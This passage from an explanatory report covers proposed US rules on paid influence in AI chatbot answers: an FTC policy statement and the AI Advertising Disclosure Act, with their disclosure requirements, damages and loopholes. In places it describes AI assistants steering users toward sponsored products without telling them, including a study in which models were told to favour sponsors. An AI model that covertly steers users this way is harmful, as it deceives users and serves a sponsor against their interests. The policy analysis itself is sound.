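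In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly distort their systems' answers, and took comments until 31 July. The statement concerns ideological aims, not payments, but it rests on the same ban on deception. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* describes the principle that the further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent the disclosure has to be. That principle would apply equally to ads.

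### A bill on ads in AI answers

In August 2026 Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that deals with payments directly. The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026) would apply to AI tools with more than 50,000 monthly users. Congress hasn't passed it.

The bill would require the tool's operator to disclose when a commercial deal influences an answer, even if the user hadn't asked about products. This covers answers that mention or omit a brand because of a deal, and answers that draw on instructions or training data that a sponsor provided or paid for. A plain-language notice would have to appear with or before the answer, and users could ask whether a deal had affected any answer they received. Operators would also have to keep an up-to-date internal register of their deals. Investigators could start with the register instead of having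 to find incriminating emails, although a company that hides a deal could also leave it out.

People harmed by a violation could sue for $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. The AI assistant in the table gained €1 by steering and expected to lose €0.50, but if even one in a hundred users who received an undisclosed paid recommendation won $1,000, its expected loss would be $10 per user. But users who can't detect the ads won't sue, so the penalty depends on someone else exposing the ads.

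*Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose Paid Content* (2026), an announcement from Magaziner's office, cites a study as finding that almost all AI models favoured sponsored flights over cheaper ones. If this is Wu and colleagues' experiment, the announcement overstates the result, since several models did not usually recommend the sponsored flight, and the researchers had told all of them to favour sponsors. The bill would cover a travel site that gave its chatbot the same instruction as part of a deal with an airline.

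The rule on training data could be hard to apply. If one sponsor had paid for a small part of the data used to fine-tune a model, every answer might need a notice, including answers about history homework, and users would learn to ignore it.

The bill defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange, such as money for influence. There is no exchange when a model recommends its own maker's services, so the bill wouldn't require a notice. It also wouldn't require one if a company redesigned its assistant to keep people talking longer so that they saw more of the labelled ads below the answers.
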